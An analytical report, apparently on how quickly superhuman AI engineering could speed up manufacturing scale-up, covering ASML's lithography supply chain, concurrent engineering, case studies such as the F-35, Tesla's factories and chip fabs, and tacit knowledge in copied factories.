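Shorter assembly times also free clean-room space. At 65 machines a year and 22 weeks each, ASML has 27 or 28 machines in its clean rooms at any time. If each took 15.5 weeks, ASML could make about 92 a year in the same space, more than it plans for 2027. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet says both 30% increases fit into the existing buildings, according to Benzinga's transcript *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Further expansion is slower. ASML broke ground on a large new site in Eindhoven in September 2026 and expects to complete the first phase in 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand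 outruns supply* (2026).

### Why suppliers have to expand too

ASML can make little use of its clean-room space without mirrors for its machines. Carl Zeiss SMT is its only supplier of these and other critical optical parts, and ASML's 2025 annual report states that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can make. Zeiss can build complete optical columns at only two sites, both in Germany. It moved staff into the first new building at one of them in July 2026, four years after breaking ground, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026).

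The mirrors are also slow to make. A standard EUV mirror takes months and a High-NA mirror about a year, according to Winston, who writes about the industry. Zeiss has to polish each mirror extremely smooth and correct its surface with an ion beam. Working on more mirrors at once would raise output, but each mirror would still take as long. It would also require more polishing and measuring equipment, which would have to be built too. The vacuum chamber that Zeiss uses to check High-NA mirrors weighs more than 150 tonnes and has over 100,000 parts.

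Expansion can take longer than any single supplier needs if suppliers wait for each other. Suppose that ASML, its mirror supplier and the maker of the polishing machines each need two years to expand. The whole expansion takes six years if each waits for its customer to finish, but only two if they all start together. A superhuman planner could help by working out which of ASML's approximately 5,100 suppliers will run short first and telling them early.

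Suppliers also need a reason to trust the forecast, because they lose money on idle equipment. ASML has partly addressed this by providing money up front. Tom's Hardware reports that at the end of 2025 it had €1.91 billion in loans outstanding to Zeiss SMT and had made €1.19 billion in advance payments. Forecasts can also be too low. ASML had expected much lower demand for its immersion machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light, so it started 2026 slowly when demand recovered.

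Better designs offer a way around some of this. ASML's current low-NA machine prints 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor. ASML expects 30% more machines in 2027 to add about 45% more wafer capacity, because they will be faster on average. It also sells upgrades for machines that customers already own. Many of these are software and need little machine time to install (ASML, July 2026). Superhuman engineering could have its quickest effect on software upgrades, since they need no new mirrors. Larger gains need new hardware. In early 2026 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source that should allow 330 wafers an hour, but it doesn't expect to reach that speed in a product until 2031.

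### Queue time and build time

An EUV machine arrives more than a year after the order, according to TNW, although it spends only four or five months in the clean rooms. Making the mirrors and other parts takes some of the remaining time, and the order spends the rest in a queue. In October 2026 some customers were already interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030.

The wait for a new machine depends on the backlog and the rate of output. Suppose that ASML has orders for 130 machines and ships 65 a year, so a new order takes two years. If it shipped 85 a year, the wait would fall to about 18 months, and at 110 a year it would fall to about 14 months. Cutting assembly from 22 weeks to 15 without raising output would make a delivery at most seven weeks earlier.

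A single buyer can shorten its own wait without any of this by ordering before its product is ready or paying another customer to give up its place. A buyer that needs only older technology may find a used machine, and ASML sold eight refurbished ones in the third quarter of 2026. Mould buyers have similar options. ZetarMold treats machining time as fixed, but schedule priority, overtime and parallel work as negotiable. Working in parallel can save two to three weeks on an urgent mould.

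Moving one buyer up the queue usually delays another. An AI company with plenty of money could equip its first factory quickly this way, but not a whole industry, because the total number of machines would stay the same. AI could even lengthen the queues. ASML attributes the present shortage to demand from AI, and if superhuman engineering let many firms finish their designs sooner, they would order machines sooner too.

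## How far can product design and production preparation overlap?

A firm can order dies and machines before it finishes designing the product, so that the months of toolmaking overlap with design work. But if a panel changes after its die is made, the die may have to be scrapped. The time saved depends on how much of the design changes late and how much finished work each change spoils.

### Concurrent engineering and set-based design

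In sequential development, product engineers finish the design and pass the drawings to production engineers, who plan the process and order the tools. If no press can form a panel, the drawings go back to the product engineers and part of the work has to be redone. Concurrent engineering means designing the product and its production together. Production engineers comment on the first sketches, and toolmakers start before all the dimensions are final.

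Firms also differ in how many designs they keep open. Many choose one early and modify it until it meets the requirements. Liker (2021), in *Front-Load Your Design Process By Using Set-Based Design*, calls this point-based design and describes how teams that commit too early spend most of their effort fixing problems. In set-based design, teams instead keep several options open for each part and eliminate options as evidence rules them out. A team designing a motor housing might develop a cast, a pressed and a welded version, then drop the cast one when a simulation shows that the metal won't fill its thin walls. Production planners narrow their own options at the same time, so if they couldn't make one of the housings, they can rule it out before anyone draws it in detail.

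Many firms practice concurrent engineering without set-based design, overlapping the work on a single design. Most measurements of overlap come from these firms.

### Car makers in the 1980s

*Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) compared 29 new car models that 20 companies launched between 1980 and 1987. It measured lead time from the start of concept work to launch. Its engineering hours exclude production engineering, which few of the companies tracked.

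| | Japan | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| Average lead time, months | 42.6 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Engineering hours, millions | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Hours including suppliers' work and reused parts, millions | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Die cutting starts | Before the last prototype is complete | After | After |
| Design changes as a share of body-die costs | 10–20% | 30–50% | 10–30% |
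| Launches delayed | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 |

Part of the Japanese lead came from simpler cars and from suppliers who did more of the engineering. Adjusting for both factors reduces the estimated lead from about 20 months to 12.5.

Overlap seems to explain some of the rest, but only when combined with good communication. The researchers added up the lengths of the engineering stages and divided the total by the calendar time the stages took together, so a ratio of 1 would mean no overlap. Japanese projects averaged 1.63, American ones 1.53 and European ones 1.37. American projects overlapped their stages nearly as much as Japanese ones, yet took about as long as European ones. More overlap went with shorter lead times among the Japanese projects (a correlation of −0.64), but there was no significant relationship in the other two regions.

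Clark and colleagues attribute this to how the engineers exchanged information. Japanese product engineers typically released drawings to the die engineers three times, starting with unfinished versions, and the two groups talked informally in between. American product engineers usually released drawings twice, and the groups communicated mostly through formal channels and large meetings. American die engineers started early on assumptions that often proved wrong, which would explain the high cost of changes. *Information hiding in product development* (Yassine, Joglekar and colleagues) describes a similar effect in projects where teams work in parallel but exchange results late. Solved problems keep coming back, and the project alternates between running on schedule and falling behind.

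Faster development did not disrupt the start of production. In a smaller group of 12 firms, Japanese factories needed an average of four months to return to normal productivity after a new model started, and 1.4 months to return to normal quality. American factories took five months for productivity and 11 for quality, and European factories took 12 months for both.

The evidence is limited because companies chose which projects to submit and tended to pick successes. The researchers also left overlap out of their main statistical analysis because measuring it across thousands of tasks would have cost too much. But an earlier study led by Edwin Mansfield, which Clark and colleagues cite, also found that projects with more overlap finished sooner. It covered 29 innovations in chemicals, machinery and electronics. Managers in that study expected overlap to raise costs.

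American and European car makers later narrowed the gap with Japanese firms, partly by overlapping more, according to *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry* (Ellison, Clark and colleagues, 1995). By 2004, a new car on an existing platform took 16 months in the United States, 15 in Europe and 13 in Japan, according to WardsAuto's *Detroit Faster on Its Feet*. These figures run from an approved clay model to the first saleable car, so they are not comparable with the lead times of the 1980s. Still, they suggest that car makers have already taken much of the gain from ordinary overlap, so AI would have to improve on a process that is already concurrent.

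### Toyota's late decisions

Toyota went further than its competitors in keeping design options open. *The Second Toyota Paradox* (Ward, Liker, Cristiano and Sobek, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1995) reports that Toyota gave its suppliers firm specifications very late, and that the suppliers built many more prototypes than usual, "in some cases to an apparently absurd degree". Yet Toyota was among the fastest developers in the industry. According to Machine Design's *How to Develop Products like Toyota*, the company typically developed at least two full-scale models of a car in parallel, while its engineers worked out structures for several styling ideas and checked whether factories could make them.

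The researchers' explanation is that a team with several options rarely has to start again, because if one design fails a test, another is already well advanced. WardsAuto, citing Liker, reports that Toyota then freezes a vehicle's specifications a year before production and typically does not change the design for the first two years afterwards.

It is hard to say how much of Toyota's speed came from this. The 1995 article relies on interviews about 18 product lines at 15 suppliers, and on talks with car makers' staff, about half of them at Toyota. Its comparison of development times is also uncertain, because official development time is counted from management approval, and Toyota's engineers claimed that Chrysler's had worked twice as long on the body before that point. Liker recalls that Mazda and Nissan mainly used point-based design and that the idea of set-based design made little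 sense to them, so set-based design can't explain why Japanese firms as a group were fast. *Toyota’s Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering*, a follow-up by Sobek, Ward and Liker in MIT Sloan Management Review, warns that their most striking prototype counts were extremes, and that building more prototypes or deciding later would not by itself improve a firm's development.

### When overlap pays

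*A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, 1997) bases the decision to overlap on how quickly upstream information, such as a part's dimensions, settles towards its final value, and on how much downstream work, such as toolmaking, a change would spoil. Overlap is worthwhile when the information settles early and a change would spoil little downstream work.

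Many changes to a product's design don affect the factory floor. Its builders need to know roughly how heavy the machines will be, but a few extra centimetres on the product won't matter. A hardened steel mould has to match the part to a fraction of a millimetre, so few changes to the part can be made without altering the mould. Toolmakers can sometimes allow for later changes by leaving spare metal on a die, since cutting more away is easier than adding it back. Reusing an existing part also helps, because its dimensions are already final. Among the 29 car projects, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of newly designed parts was associated with almost three months' more lead time.

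Work on stamping dies can be split in the same way. A firm needs less information to order the rough casting than to machine the final surface, so it can order the casting first. Toyota's engineers disagreed about whether they did this deliberately. Some said they would order castings before fixing the body's main dimensions only if a programme was behind schedule.

The average saving from overlap is simple to calculate. Let t be the length of the overlap, p the chance that a late change forces rework, and r the delay from that rework. The average saving is

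t − p × r.

Suppose a firm starts making tools six months before the design is final, with a 30% chance of needing eight months of rework. On average, it saves 6 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.6 months. If better prediction cuts the chance of rework to 5%, it saves 5.6 months. It would break even on time at a 75% chance. At a 30% chance, though, three projects in ten would finish two months later than if the firm had waited, and the firm would have paid for some of the tools twice.

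Paying twice may still be worth it. Clark and colleagues estimate that each day of delay could cost the maker of a very successful car up to nearly $1 million in lost profits, in 1980s prices. At that rate, an average saving of 3.6 months would be worth about $110 million.

Starting production preparation even earlier saves more time if the design stays the same, but the design is then more likely to change after preparation has begun. Some invented probabilities illustrate how this limits overlap, again assuming that a change causes eight months of rework.

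| Months of overlap | Chance of rework today | Average saving, months | Chance with better prediction | Average saving, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2.6 | 1% | 2.9 |
| 6 | 30% | 3.6 | 5% | 5.6 |
| 9 | 70% | 3.4 | 20% | 7.4 |

With today's chances, the firm does best with six months of overlap, but better prediction would raise that to nine months and roughly double the average saving. So a superhuman engineer could save time by avoiding rework and by making it reasonable to start sooner.

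### Could AI predict late changes?

Some late changes result from faults that are already visible in the drawings, such as two parts that collide or a bolt that a tool can't reach. Liker reports that Toyota's most senior experts can predict the outcome of a test by looking at a drawing. A superhuman engineer should be able to do this for every part of a product, and could check each new version within minutes, without needing capable robots.

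Other faults appear only in physical tests, such as when a new material cracks after a year of use. Process models help with these to the extent that somebody has already measured similar materials. Some changes have nothing to do with the engineering, such as when a customer wants more range, a regulator changes a rule, or a supplier goes bankrupt. AI could not foresee all of these, but a shorter programme leaves less time for them to happen.

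Predictions would have to be very accurate because a product has many parts. Suppose a product needs 30 slow tools, each with an independent 5% chance of rework, and remaking one or more delays the launch by eight months. The chance that at least one needs remaking is 79%, so a six-month overlap would make the launch about a week later on average. To reduce the overall chance to 5%, each tool's chance would have to be about one in 600. Firms can reduce the problem by starting early only on parts they are sure of, but then the uncertain parts may determine the launch date.

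AI might help more reliably with communication. Clark and colleagues found that projects with more engineers tended to take longer, even after they controlled for the kind of car. Japanese projects averaged about 485 engineers, and American and European ones about 900. An AI system could read every change as soon as somebody makes it and work out which tools it affects. Copies of the system could do most of the engineering without waiting for meetings. This might allow large teams to overlap their work as smoothly as small ones do now, though they would still have to agree on whose requirements to relax when they conflict.

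### Carrying many designs at once

Human teams can develop only a few complete designs. If a product has ten main components and each has three plausible versions, there are 59,049 combinations. AI systems could analyse many of these in detail and keep the best few hundred up to date as results come in. If a test ruled out one version of a component, a complete design without it would already exist.

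Making production tools for every candidate design would be far too expensive, but a firm could perhaps afford to make the slowest-to-produce tools for two of them. If each design has a 30% chance of needing rework and their faults are independent, both will need rework only 9% of the time. The average saving from a six-month overlap then rises from 3.6 months to 5.3. But if a single cause, such as a change of battery supplier, would force rework on both designs, the second set of tools saves no time.

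An engineer quoted in Machine Design warns that planning production while the design is still unstable often leads to expensive tooling that the firm throws away. The engineer recommends that design and manufacturing staff first agree on the main trade-offs, then plan the process and the details together. AI could apply this approach to a large set of designs by looking for those that share the tools with the longest lead times. If every motor design still under consideration uses the same housing, the firm can order the housing mould and leave the shape of the cooling fins open for another two months.

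### Vaccine doses before approval

Vaccine makers normally wait for trial results before mass-producing a vaccine, because many candidates fail. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government's Operation Warp Speed paid several companies to prepare factories and make doses while trials were still running. Pfizer took a similar risk, largely with its own money. When the US regulator authorised Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020, the first shipments left the factory within days.

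This kind of overlap suited the model well because each company had chosen its vaccine's formula before the final trial and planned to keep it. The main uncertainty left was whether the vaccine worked and was safe. A failure would waste the doses but would not delay any other company's vaccine. Merck, for example, dropped both of its candidates in January 2021 after weak early results, while Pfizer and Moderna continued deliveries. Governments had paid for several vaccines and let the trials rule some out. They could accept the wasted doses because each month of the pandemic cost far more.

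Paying for at-risk production removed the wait after approval, but companies still had to get the process right. Pfizer had hoped to make 100 million doses in 2020 but halved the target, partly because raw materials took longer to obtain than expected. In early 2021, a contractor making two different vaccines at its Baltimore plant contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's with an ingredient of the other, ruining about 15 million doses.

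### Building the F-35 during testing

The F-35 fighter aircraft shows the risk of overlapping design and production when design information settles slowly and changes are expensive. The US government signed the first production contract in 2007, within a year of the first flight and long before testing had ended. In 2010, a bulkhead in the short take-off version cracked about 1,500 hours into a durability test meant to simulate 16,000. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, had to redesign the part for later aircraft and strengthen those it had already built.

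Every aircraft built before a test finds a fault adds to the cost of fixing it. If the factory makes three a month and the fault appears after two years, 72 aircraft need the repair. The F-35 programme's managers at one point estimated that such changes to early aircraft would cost about $1.7 billion. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, said in 2012 that starting production so early had been "acquisition malpractice". The Pentagon approved full-rate production only in March 2024, after Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft.

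The retrofits cost less than half a percent of the programme's purchase cost (then nearly $400 billion), which could be a reasonable price for having aircraft years earlier. But the figure excludes the time aircraft spent in repair and the limited capabilities of those waiting for upgrades. An AI system that predicted the crack would have made the early start cheaper. Without that prediction, the cheapest remedy would have been to build fewer aircraft until the durability test had run longer.

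### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla started making its Model 3 in July 2017 and planned to reach 5,000 a week by the end of that year. To save time, it skipped some of the usual trials with temporary tools and went more directly to production tooling. It also designed an unusually automated factory alongside the car. Tesla reported making 2,425 Model 3s in the last quarter of 2017, fewer than 200 a week. It reached 5,000 in a week at the end of June 2018, six months late.

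Much of the trouble came from the production system. A battery line in Nevada did not work as planned, so Tesla had to redesign parts of it and rewrite its software. In the car plant, some robots and conveyors slowed production. Tesla removed some of this equipment, hired more workers and built another assembly line in a large tent. In April 2018, its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the excessive automation a mistake.

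Tesla could have found many of these problems on a pilot line before it installed the full equipment. Better simulation might also have exposed some of them, especially those in the control software. It is unclear whether Tesla's approach saved time overall, because nobody knows how long a more cautious launch would have taken. A year from first production to 5,000 cars a week is not obviously slow, since some established European factories in the 1980s took as long to return to normal productivity after introducing a new model. But Tesla paid for the full factory while it was selling few cars, and Musk later said that the company had come within weeks of running out of money.

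## How fast have new factories been built and started?

Getting tools and machines early saves little time if there is no factory to put them in. Companies sometimes report building a factory in months or even weeks, but they measure to different milestones. They may count from ground-breaking until the building is finished, the first product is made, or the factory reaches its planned output. A finished building may have no working machines, and the first product may be a test unit not meant for sale.

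Moment Energy (2026), a Canadian company that turns used car batteries into storage systems, described a new factory as operational six weeks after announcing it. The company may have started work before the announcement, and it expects the factory to produce 1 GWh of storage only by 2030. Hadrian (2026), a US manufacturer, opened a plant for submarine parts in a former railcar factory in March 2026, but expects the first phase to reach full production only later, within 24 months of the contract award.

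Measuring build time from the ground-breaking ceremony can also mislead. American Battery Factory held its ceremony near Tucson, Arizona, in October 2023 but had only just begun construction in November 2026, after years of trouble raising money, according to *$1.2B Tucson battery factory moves ahead after years of delays*.

### Tesla's Shanghai car plant

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is probably the best-known record. Tesla went from permits to a finished plant in 168 working days, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, gives eight months from ground-breaking to trial cars. The 168 days exclude days off, so they span nearly eight months at five working days a week, or about six and a half at six.

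Tesla broke ground on 7 January 2019, under a construction permit that allowed work after 29 December 2018, according to Wikipedia's *Gigafactory Shanghai*. If crews worked six-day weeks, the 168 working days ended in mid-July, which fits a photo caption in Caixin Global's *The Building of Tesla's Shanghai's Gigafactory* (2021) that puts completion in July. If they worked five-day weeks and took public holidays off, the 168 days ended around the start of September. The Project Management Institute's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) ends the count at the final electrical work. The trial cars came in about September, so both accounts can be right, since one ends with the building and the other with the first product. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which models the growth of an automated economy, omits the word "working" and treats the 168 days as about six months.

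Tesla reported in October 2019 that its Shanghai plant had taken ten months to build and was ready for production. It handed the first cars to 15 employees on 30 December, 357 days after construction began, according to Wccftech's *Tesla has Commenced Model 3 Deliveries From its Shanghai Gigafactory*. The first phase had a planned capacity of 250,000 cars a year, according to The B1M's *Progress on Tesla's Gigafactory in Shanghai Revealed*, or about 21,000 a month. The China Passenger Car Association counted about 21,600 sales of Chinese-built Model 3s in November 2020, so the plant probably reached its planned output around then, 22 months after construction began.

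Some of the work was also done before the counted period began. Tesla signed its agreement with the city in July 2018 and got the land in October, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai*. It took about 28 months to get from the agreement to planned output, roughly five times as long as 168 calendar days.

### Ordinary plants in China and the West

Denain and Rivière estimate that a company with unlimited money and demand could build a robot factory in six to nine months in China, where 10 to 12 months is usual, and in two years or more in most Western countries. They assume that human engineers and managers run the project, so superhuman engineering might be faster. But their best reference point is the eight months Tesla took to produce trial cars. A robot factory that followed the same path would produce its first trial robots after eight months and reach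 its planned output more than a year after that.

Tesla later built another Shanghai factory about as quickly, to make Megapacks, large batteries that store electricity for power grids. It broke ground in May 2024 and started production nine months later, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). The city says this was three months faster than the car plant, but it counts the car plant's production as starting in January 2020. If the trial cars of September 2019 count as the start, the Megapack factory was about a month slower.

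Tesla's plant near Berlin is a useful comparison with its Shanghai plant because the same company built both at about the same time. Tesla began clearing the Berlin site in early 2020 and delivered the first cars in March 2022, about 25 months later, compared with 12 months in Shanghai. It built much of the plant under provisional permits, and the final approval came less than three weeks before the first deliveries. A year after opening, the plant made 5,000 cars in a week, about half the rate needed for the planned 500,000 a year. Permits do not account for the whole difference between Berlin and Shanghai, because the pandemic also disrupted work in Berlin and the plant introduced new production methods.

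Other recent projects in the United States are no faster. Qcells, a South Korean solar company, announced its second factory complex in Georgia in 2023. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Solar panel maker Qcells ramps up production at Cartersville plant* (2026), it began making solar cells there in June 2026 and aimed for full production by the end of September. The complex was already making panels with cells from elsewhere, so it could earn money before the slower parts were ready. Tesla began site work on a solar factory in Texas in November 2026 and plans to start commercial operation in early 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Kicks Off Work On Project Crystal Sun*. That is more than two years, compared with nine months for Tesla's factory in Shanghai.

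### Converting Ford's Louisville plant

A company can avoid much of the construction by converting an existing factory. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting a US car plant takes six to ten months. They cite an eight-to-ten-month conversion of Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles, but that conversion was far from finished when they published in April 2026. The eight-to-ten-month figure matches a union forecast from a year earlier, which Ford Authority's *Ford Louisville Assembly Plant Will Close Later This Year For Retooling* (2025) reported before the plant closed.

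Ford ended production of the Escape and Corsair at its Louisville plant on 17 December 2025, according to MarkLines' *Ford Escape, Lincoln Corsair production ends at Louisville Assembly*. In August 2026 it announced that it had finished converting the plant in under a year, but later that day it corrected itself and said work was still under way, according to Kothari's *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck*. By then, crews had removed 25,000 tons of old equipment and poured concrete over 230,000 square feet of floor.

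Ford had built its first electric pickups on the new line by November, about eleven months after the closure, according to InsideEVs' *Ford's Radical New EV Manufacturing Process Is Already Building Trucks*. This was ahead of the date given in August, the first quarter of 2027. But the trucks are for testing, and Ford does not plan to deliver any to customers until late 2027. It still has to check that suppliers can make good parts at the full rate.

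So the forecast of eight to ten months was close for the plant's first vehicles, but customers will wait about two years from the closure, which is no shorter than Denain and Rivière's lower figure for a new Western factory. The Louisville truck is a new design, and Ford is also changing the assembly method so that workers build the front, middle and rear separately and join them near the end. Converting a plant to make a familiar product might therefore be much quicker.

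### Chip fabs

Chip fabs usually take longer to build than car plants because they need clean rooms, protection from vibration and large supplies of water and electricity. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC built a fab in Kumamoto, Japan, that is well known for its speed. Crews worked around the clock, starting in April 2022 and finishing the building in about 20 months. TSMC opened the fab in February 2024 and began volume production that December, 32 months after construction began.

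*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) used an industry database to calculate build times for 635 greenfield fabs that began production between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was 682 days, or about 22 months. Japan was the fastest region at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. The Americas averaged 736 days and Southeast Asia 781.

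Kumamoto was slow by this measure, taking 32 months to reach volume production, well above the Japanese average of about 19. This may be partly because the database counts an earlier step as production and many older fabs were smaller and simpler. Kumamoto's reputation for speed comes from the construction of its building, which was ready a year before volume production began.

The gap between countries has widened. Fabs in the United States took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s. In the 2010s, the average was 675 days in China and 642 in Taiwan. VerWey blames US permits for part of the gap, but these counts start when construction begins, and by then a company has most of its permits. Permits can still cause delays later. Intel once got a flexible air permit for a fab in Oregon that let it make 150 to 200 equipment and process changes without separate approvals.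 This avoided hundreds of business days of delay, though many of those delays could have overlapped.

The US average for the 2010s also covers only 22 fabs, so a single project can shift it a lot. Intel started building Fab 42 in Arizona in 2011, left it empty for several years when demand was weak, and opened it in 2020. Permits and slow construction didn't cause that delay, but if the database counts Fab 42 as one project of about 3,300 days, it raises the average by more than 100 days.

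Permits matter more before construction. VerWey cites a 2017 White House report in which air permits for some large US projects took 12 to 18 months. Full federal environmental reviews averaged 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, but many factories don't need one. Exyte, which designs and builds fabs, says building one takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. It attributes the difference to permits and to American crews not building around the clock.

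The table compares the main cases. Where a company has given only a target, the table marks it as planned.

| Plant | Start | Building finished | First product | Planned output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla cars, Shanghai | Jan 2019 | Jul–Sep 2019 | Trial cars about Sep 2019; deliveries Dec 2019 | About Nov 2020 |
| Tesla Megapacks, Shanghai | May 2024 | Unclear | Feb 2025 | Unclear |
| Tesla cars, Berlin | Early 2020 | Unclear | Deliveries Mar 2022 | After Mar 2023 |
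| Ford conversion, Louisville | Dec 2025 (closure) | After mid-Aug 2026 | Test trucks by Nov 2026; deliveries planned for late 2027 | Unclear |
| TSMC chips, Kumamoto | Apr 2022 | Dec 2023 | Volume production Dec 2024 | Unclear |
| Qcells solar cells, Georgia | 2023 (announcement) | Unclear | Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 (planned) |

### Why a data centre is easier

In 2024, Elon Musk's AI company xAI built a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. It installed 100,000 Nvidia processors in a former appliance factory and used mobile gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power. Nvidia reported that xAI started training a model 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived.

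A factory can't start this quickly, because a data centre's machines arrive finished and already tested. Nvidia and its suppliers had spent years on the difficult manufacturing. The servers also work in parallel, so xAI could begin using some of them before the rest were running. If 1% of the servers fail, the data centre loses about 1% of its capacity, whereas a car line missing one station out of a hundred may make no saleable cars.

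Colossus shows how quickly a company can install and connect equipment when it has a building, money and priority with a supplier. The same approach could shorten those steps in a factory, but the factory would then still have to go through the learning cycles of ramp-up.

### What the fast projects had in common

Both Shanghai plants made products that Tesla already knew how to make. Its engineers had spent 2017 and 2018 fixing the Model 3 line in California, so they knew which automation to leave out in Shanghai. Kumamoto uses older chip processes that TSMC had run for years in Taiwan. Superhuman engineering could adapt a proven factory design to a new site within days and develop standard designs that suit many products. This would shorten the engineering and make it safer to order equipment early. A proven factory design helps less if the product is new.

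Ordering early is the easiest of these advantages for AI to provide without robots. If a machine takes 14 months to arrive and the building will be ready for it in month 18, the builder has to order it by month 4. An AI planner that tracks thousands of such deadlines would miss fewer of them. But the builder also needs the money and a place in the supplier's queue, and setup and qualification still take time after delivery, as the analyst Tu Le pointed out while Tesla was building in Shanghai (Tesmanian, *Chinese Workers going into their morning shift*).

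How long permits take depends mostly on governments. In Shanghai, the public consultation on the plant's environmental impact lasted ten working days, Wikipedia reports. In the United States, Micron, Amkor and SK hynix have faced long permit processes or local opposition, according to Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'*. An AI system could write complete applications quickly, find conflicts with the rules before officials do, and choose sites that need fewer approvals. Officials could also use AI to review applications faster. But an AI system could not legally shorten a consultation period or stop residents from objecting.

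Governments can also prepare sites before anyone needs them. VerWey reports that Singapore has industrial estates for chipmakers with power and roads already in place, and that some of the buildings have chilled water, bulk gas supply and protection from vibration. A firm that moves into such a building can skip much of the construction. Preparing sites this way requires advance investment but no new technology.

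Nearby suppliers help too, and building a supplier network can take longer than building the factory. Manufacturing Today's *Tesla's next frontier runs through Shanghai* credits the local concentration of suppliers with reducing lead times. Local suppliers mattered less for the first cars, since Tesla said only about 30% of parts were made locally when deliveries began. AI could find suppliers and help them meet specifications, but a region without foundries or toolmakers would have to build those first.

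Round-the-clock construction needs more workers, or robots, because one crew working 40 hours covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week. Running three or four crews does not make a project three or four times as fast, since concrete still needs time to harden and crews get in each other's way. Even so, Exyte regards round-the-clock work as a major reason for Taiwan's construction speed. Few American builders have experience with fabs, and they compete for workers with other industries, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*. Even without capable robots, AI could schedule the available workers better and guide less experienced ones through difficult tasks. If capable robots were available, they could work the night shifts. *The AI Industrial Explosion* guesses that robot crews could put up factory structures in three to six months, but no one has tested this.

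Tesla's plants in Shanghai and Berlin suggest that how fast a factory can be built and started depends a lot on its location. Tesla planned both, but the Berlin plant took 13 months longer to deliver its first cars. A better planner might have saved some of that time, for example by expecting the objections to the German site, but would still have faced the same courts and approval rules.

### How typical are the records?

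Companies and governments publicise their fastest projects, so a list of records mostly contains projects where little went wrong. Luck alone could make a record much faster than a typical project. Suppose, for illustration, that similar factories take 24 months on average, with normally distributed build times and a standard deviation of six months. Even if all the builders were equally skilled, the fastest of 100 factories would take about nine months on average. That builder's next factory would probably take about 24 months.

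Tesla built quickly in Shanghai twice, so luck can't explain all of its speed. But both projects had strong support from the city. A government can give one prominent factory quick permits and the best contractors, but it would struggle to do this for many at once. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building all 20 at once would take 40,000 workers, at 2,000 per factory, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

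Even large datasets leave out many bad outcomes. VerWey counted only fabs that had started production by December 2020, which excludes abandoned projects and slow ones that began late in the decade. A fab begun in January 2019, for example, counts only if it took less than two years. This probably makes the average times for the 2010s too low, especially in countries where many projects started late in the decade.

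Such a dataset can miss delays and failures like those in the battery industry. Real construction of the Tucson factory began three years after its ceremony. Kore Power cancelled a similar plant elsewhere in Arizona, and the Swedish battery maker Northvolt went bankrupt in 2025. Better engineering might have made these companies more attractive to lenders, but lenders also worry about demand and government policy. A forecast for many new factories should therefore start from ordinary build times, account for the risk that some never open, and then subtract the time AI could save.

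## Why do copies of working factories fail, and could AI supply what is missing?

A copy of a working factory sometimes makes bad parts for months or years, even when the company has the drawings, the list of machines and the recipe for every step. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described such a case in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A machine for blowing light bulbs, imported to Hungary, failed for a year to make one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

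### What the drawings leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot. Polanyi wrote in a later book that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, stays upright without being able to explain how.

Some of a factory's know-how is unwritten only because nobody bothered to record it. For example, a technician may know that one furnace runs four degrees too hot, and would say so if asked. Other know-how consists of physical skill and trained senses. A machinist's fingertip can feel a step of 0.025 mm that a video would not show, but a beginner can't learn to feel it from a description. A factory may also depend on something nobody knows about, such as an impurity in a raw material, that a copy may lack.

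Each gap needs a different remedy. An interview would reveal the furnace setting. The machinist's touch must be learned through practice or replaced with a sensor that does the same job. Only measurements and experiments would reveal the impurity.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had developed. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that none of them succeeded from published papers alone. Every laboratory that built a working laser had been in personal contact with people who already had one. Some failed even with such contact, partly because rival scientists would answer questions but volunteer nothing further.

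Collins later explained that the laser worked only if the wire between the capacitors and the upper electrode was short. Builders who copied the layout of a working laser got a short wire without knowing that it mattered. Others put the heavy capacitors in a more convenient place, which made the wire longer, and their lasers did not work.

### Fogbank and jet engines

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some US nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped, and later needed more to refurbish the warheads. By then few records of the process remained, and almost everyone who had worked on it had retired or left, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), a study of why countries struggle to copy advanced weapons. Making the material again took about ten years. It cost more than $90 million according to the study, but $69 million according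 to the same researchers' summary in The Washington Post, *Is China’s Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019).

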